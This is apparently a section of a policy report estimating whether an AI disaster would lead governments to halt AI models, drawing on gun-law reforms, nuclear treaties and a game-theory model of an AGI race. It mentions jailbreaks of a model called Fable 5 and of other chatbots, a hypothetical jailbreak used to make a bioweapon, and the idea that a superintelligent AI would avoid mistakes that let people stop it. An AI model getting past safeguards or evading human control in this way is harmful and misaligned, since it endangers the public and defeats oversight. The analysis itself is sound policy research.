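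**A disease of disputed origin.** If people accepted that AI was involved, ten thousand deaths would be above the range for licensing and inside the range for a class of models. Here they do not accept it, so neither range applies, and COVID-19 suggests that the dispute could last for years. The cause is again the most important input. Even a clear finding that AI was involved might not be enough if the disease's designer had used an open model from a small company. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, covers a system offered to others only if it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

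The 2% estimate is probably too low because it counts only halts that follow agreement on the cause, and President Trump restricted risky virus research without such agreement. If there were even a one-in-twenty chance that a president would halt a model while the cause was still disputed, that would add 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 percentage points, and bring the total to about 6%. Public fear also doesn't always follow the evidence. AI Impacts connects mad cow disease with Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although those crops had nothing to do with the disease. A range of 1% to 10% seems reasonable for a halt on AI, with new rules for laboratories and DNA suppliers much more likely.

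### A comparison with grades for types of event

An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 grades types of event as pass, uncertain or fail on seven criteria instead of estimating probabilities. The criteria are whether the event is likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and surprising, whether it looks like the work of AI, and whether it turns people against AI development. Its writers want a halt to frontier development and doubt that a disaster will bring one.

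They reach much the same view of diseases. A pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to link to AI, and governments might want more AI to help fight it. Cyberattacks on infrastructure would be easier to attribute to AI. However, the writers doubt that another cyberattack would surprise anyone, since people are used to them, and expect most of the reaction to go into AI for defence. They also rate military uses, which are not among the four events above. Images of armed robots facing a crowd would be shocking, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer. A government whose forces benefited from AI would have little reason to restrict it.

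Their last criterion, backlash against AI, is not a separate input in the product above. The fourth input partly covers it, because an official who wants AI for defence is less willing to stop a model. Someone who thinks 0.4 doesn't reflect this could add a fifth input. A value of 0.6 would lower the estimate for the cyberattack from 11% to 7%, or from 37% to 22% with a suspension power.

The analysis is more pessimistic overall, partly because it counts only a response strong enough to prevent superintelligence. An 18-day halt on one company's models clearly falls short of that. By that standard, its pessimism is consistent with the estimate of a 1% chance of a halt on a whole class of models after 60 deaths.

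They also list an eighth criterion, whether a policy response is available, but do not grade it because it depends little on the type of event. Their grades would therefore be the same before and after Congress created a suspension power. The grades would also have given little reason to expect a halt on Fable 5, since a private report about a jailbreak is neither visceral nor obviously sudden.

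## Where the estimate can go wrong

Most of the disasters used for the estimate are famous because a government acted after them, so they make governments look more responsive than they are.

### The massacres that changed nothing

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Twelve days later Australia's national, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. The Conversation's *The arguments that carried Australia’s 1996 gun law reforms* counts Port Arthur as the 13th Australian massacre in 18 years in which at least five victims died. Someone who studied only Port Arthur might conclude that 35 deaths are enough to bring national reform, but national reform followed only one of the 13 massacres, or about 8%.

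The massacres before Port Arthur still mattered. In 1987, gunmen killed seven people in one Melbourne shooting and eight in another. Prime Minister Bob Hawke called a meeting of state premiers, but Queensland and Tasmania refused to join a national agreement. *The 'perfect storm' of gun control* (Alpers and Ghazarian, 2019) reports that gun control was on the agenda at 20 of 29 police ministers' conferences from 1980 onwards, and that 11 official reviews recommended much the same measures. When a new prime minister, John Howard, wanted a plan after Port Arthur, an official who had worked on the ministers' proposals prepared one in a day and a half. *Obama on US shootings*, in The Conversation, points out that Dunblane, which led Britain to ban handguns in the 1990s, was not that country's first massacre either.

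The remedy is to choose events by their harm before looking at what governments did. Eisensee and Strömberg did this when they included natural disasters that never made the American news. The Fable 5 case looks much weaker by this standard. Researchers often get past the safeguards of new models, and the GAO did so with four chatbots in 2026 without causing a halt. Fable 5 shows that a halt can happen with no deaths, but it is weak evidence of how often one will. Pessimists also tend to choose cases by their outcome, citing COVID-19 and American school shootings because so little changed.

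The estimate also covers only one event at a time. If a cyberattack by an AI agent that kills 60 people has an 11% chance of bringing a halt, the chance that at least one of three such attacks would do so is 30% if they are independent (1 − 0.89³), but they would not be. If each failure to bring a halt left behind a better bill, as in Australia, the chances might be 11%, 20% and 37%, for a total of 55%. If people got used to the attacks, the chances might be 11%, 8% and 5%, for a total of 22%.

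### Similar massacres, opposite results

Six weeks before Port Arthur, a man with four handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. Britain banned almost all private handguns within two years. After a gunman killed 26 children and staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the US Senate rejected a proposal that would only have required background checks on more gun buyers.

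Public opinion does not explain the difference. Between 90 and 95% of Australians approved of Howard's plan, and polls found that about 90% of Americans supported the background checks, according to the Yale Daily News. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) reports that families of the Sandy Hook victims pleaded with senators in person.

The American proposal won a majority in the Senate, 54 to 46, according to the Congressional Record (2013). It failed because it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill. ProPublica lists 41 Republicans and five Democrats against it, including the majority leader, Harry Reid, who voted no so that he could bring the proposal back later.

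Howard also faced state governments that could block him, because Australia's constitution left most gun law to the states. He threatened a national referendum to take that power from them, and was sure he would win. Rural voters, many of them his coalition's own supporters, were furious, and 60,000 people joined a protest in Melbourne. But the last reluctant governments gave in about ten weeks after the agreement. In Britain a judicial inquiry proposed a cautious compromise, and a campaign called Snowdrop persuaded members of Parliament to go further. The Conversation's *Dunblane 25 years on* cites research by the political scientist Steffen Hurka, who found that only some European mass shootings led to stricter laws. A political champion made reform more likely, especially one with the support of a mainstream party.

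For AI, this means counting votes before an event instead of assuming that enough legislators will change their votes in response to public outrage. Even if the president would sign a licensing bill, a party with fewer than 60 Senate seats would need votes from the other side to overcome a filibuster. With Trump opposed, the bill's supporters would need enough votes to override a veto. The estimate's input for blocking actors should therefore change after each election.

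Even if AI licensing fails in Congress, states could still pass their own laws, and Congress could pass a narrower one. New York and Connecticut tightened their gun laws within four months of the Sandy Hook shooting. In 2022 Congress passed a narrower gun law a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a mathematical reason to doubt that an accident would slow AI development. It models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental work that people can. The first to deploy wins almost everything, but if its AGI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same disaster. Each country's expected payoff is:

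Deploy first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, *D* is each country's loss in a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deploying. *S*, assumed to be close to zero, is the share of *V* that goes to the country that comes second. A country deploys when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the country deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

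Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 8, π is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *S* is 0.

| Choice | Payoff if *D* is 10 | Payoff if *D* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −2 | −7 |
| Let the rival deploy | −5 | −10 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deploying first is worth 3 more than letting the rival deploy, so an accident that convinced both governments that a disaster would be twice as bad would not change their decision. The paper calls this situation the "suicide region" because each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

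The race can even speed up if each country believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. A larger *D* then makes building AGI first seem more urgent. Some AI companies already justify racing by saying that less careful competitors would otherwise win.

The conclusion depends heavily on leaving out the table's last row, in which neither country deploys. The model excludes that outcome because it assumes that the race has started and that if one country waits, its rival will deploy. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, in which countries decide beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of going first.

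The assumption of equal losses is also a poor fit for the accidents in this report. It is reasonable for human extinction, but an accident that killed 60 Americans would mostly hurt the United States and the company responsible, so the losses would not cancel. After an accident, both governments might also conclude that AGI is less likely to be safe than they had thought. In the example, lowering π from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the prize value at which a country deploys from 2 to 4. A country would still deploy for a prize worth 8, so the change may be too small to stop the race.

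### Liability, binding rules and money

Liability does change the model's result, because only the country that deploys pays it. With *D* at 10, a liability of 10 would raise the value at which a country deploys from 2 to 12, the point where deployment stops being a losing bet. The paper recommends a liability of twice *D*, which would raise that value to 22, so that the leader also accounts for its rival's losses. The paper notes that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller amount would still help, since a liability of 2 would raise the value to 4.

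The developer would have to deposit the money beforehand and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The proposal resembles licensing, except that a developer willing to lose the deposit could still deploy without the certificate.

A binding rule that stopped both countries would move them to the last row of the table, where both are better off. But each would need to check that the other was obeying. According to the paper, these checks would probably calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, but set off a sprint near the end, when the country behind learns that its rival has almost finished. Sharing the prize would reduce the temptation to sprint. In the example with *D* at 10, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of the prize has the same effect as a liability of 20.

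A rule for American companies alone would stop them from racing each other but would not stop a foreign rival. Rivalry between countries is therefore a much better argument against a long halt on all frontier models than against suspending one model for a few weeks. If rivalry with China halved the blocking-actor input for a class of models, the estimate for that class after a 60-death cyberattack would fall from 1% to 0.5%, while the estimate for one model might hardly change.

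The expense of a halt can raise the threshold for one, even without a foreign rival. Australia bought back 659,940 guns for about A$500 million, or $15 for the average taxpayer. Compensating the owners of frontier AI companies for a permanent halt would cost far more, and their customers would lose a service that many of them use every day. The range for halting a class of models is an estimate for December 2026 and will probably need to rise as the economy comes to depend on AI.

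### When disasters lead to treaties

An agreement between governments takes more to bring about than a national halt. An online comparison of disasters proposes five conditions that make such an agreement more likely. The table applies these conditions to two nuclear accidents and a future AI accident.

| Condition | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted international body already exists | Yes | Yes | None with comparable standing |
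| The cause is clear | Yes | Yes | Depends on the event |
| The harm crosses borders | No | Yes | Depends on the event |
| Governments' interests align | Little reason for a treaty | Yes, after early Soviet secrecy | Doubtful between the United States and China |
| A workable response is ready | Mainly national rules | Yes, for warnings and assistance | Some for reporting, few for a halt |

The body in both nuclear cases was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union had both joined. Two days after the Chernobyl explosion, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and Moscow had to admit there had been an accident. Governments adopted two treaties on September 26, five months after the explosion. The IAEA's lawyers could build on voluntary guidelines it had already published on the subjects of both treaties.

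The first treaty requires a country to report the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It took effect in October 1986, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The second sets up a system for helping after an accident, but under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each country decides whether it can provide the help requested. Neither treaty closed a reactor, and both passed quickly partly because they required governments to give up so little.

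An accident that leads to no treaty can still make the response to the next one easier. Three Mile Island did not harm other countries, and it exposed faults in American regulation that the United States could fix by itself, so no treaty followed. American nuclear companies then set up an organization to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl companies worldwide copied the idea.

The five conditions are a useful checklist but not a tested theory, because many explanations can fit so few cases. After COVID-19, governments adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 without agreeing where the virus came from, though negotiations took more than three years and the United States stayed out. The estimates for an American halt do not apply to an international one. An AI disaster might well lead to a treaty on reporting incidents within months, but a treaty to halt frontier models would be much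 harder to reach, since each government would want proof that the others had stopped.

### When the reaction makes AI development faster

Governments can react strongly to a shock without restraining the technology. *Warning shots* cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which frightened Americans in 1957 and set off a space race. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the United States responded to September 11 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove.

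The same article describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, the companies might add that a more intelligent model would have noticed what he was doing. Both arguments could be partly right and still lead to faster development.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the analysis that graded types of event, makes a similar point about war. The US military's Maven system, which helps choose targets, has an estimated 80,000 users, and language models reportedly made targeting five times faster. If a rival's system caught up, American commanders would probably want a better system of their own rather than a ban. If a hostile country used AI to attack the power grid during a crisis, Americans might blame that country and hardly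 think about the technology.

Secrecy is another possible reaction. Amazon's report on Fable 5 helped shut down a model made by a company Amazon had invested in, so the next company to find such a flaw might hesitate to report it. In the comments on the online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, one reader suggests that projects might continue in secret or move abroad after an accident. Another points out that rules on nuclear power largely spared military uses.

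Forecasters should judge separately whether a measure lets someone stop a model and whether it puts more money or computing power into frontier AI, because some measures do both. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept private companies out of atomic energy while the government built more bombs. Nationalizing an AI developer could also speed up its work, so even if a forecast of nationalization proved correct, AI development might not slow.

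### Whether to rely on a disaster

People who want AI restrained disagree about how much a disaster would help their cause. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* is the most optimistic essay. It argues that COVID-19 is a bad comparison because most people saw the pandemic as natural, whereas they could blame a company for an AI disaster. It predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the public could blame millions of deaths on a large technology company's laboratory.

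The optimistic argument's main historical example, Three Mile Island, is weak because reactor orders had collapsed before 1979. The argument about blame is stronger, since regulators acted against Boeing and Cruise once they could connect the harm to a particular product. But one commenter imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city while experts disagree about whether an AI hacked its controls. In that scenario, there might be fairly convincing evidence against an AI a year later, but the explosion would no longer be news and nobody would know which AI was responsible. The optimistic argument applies only if people accept the cause, and even then a toll in the millions is far above the top of this report's ranges.

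Others argue that a disaster persuades only people who already understand what it means. One campaigner for a pause imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. Each hospital at first blames something different, such as a power cut or a faulty software update, and by the time investigators discover the pattern, the public has moved on. This argument seems right about slow or scattered harm, but less convincing about sudden harm with an obvious cause. Americans didn't need to be taught about industrial solvents before the elixir deaths changed the law. Australia's experience suggests that preparing officials may matter as much as preparing the public. Howard said it took "all of five minutes" to see what the response should be, but other people had already done a decade of work.

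Some people think concern could be enough without any disaster, because worry about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026 and job losses could add to the pressure. They also compare AI with nuclear weapons, but that comparison supports the opposite conclusion just as well, because governments understood the danger before the first weapon exploded and built it anyway. The European AI Act and California's SB 53 are better evidence because both passed without a disaster, but neither comes close to a long halt on frontier AI.

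The most pessimistic group warns that the first large accident may come too late. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy mistake that gave them time to stop it. Any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and officials might then regulate only systems like that one. Smaller warnings might not help either, because people get used to each one before the next arrives. The article cites COVID-19 as a missed warning because risky virus research was still largely unrestricted as of August 2025. The 2026 American funding ban weakens that example, although it came more than six years after the pandemic began.

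We cannot tell from history whether a superintelligent AI would give any warning, but the estimate can include the possibility that it would not. The 11% chance of a halt after a cyberattack with 60 deaths assumes that the attack happens. If the chance of such an attack while governments could still respond usefully were only 50%, the chance of a halt by this route would be 5.5%, or about 19% with a suspension power already in law.
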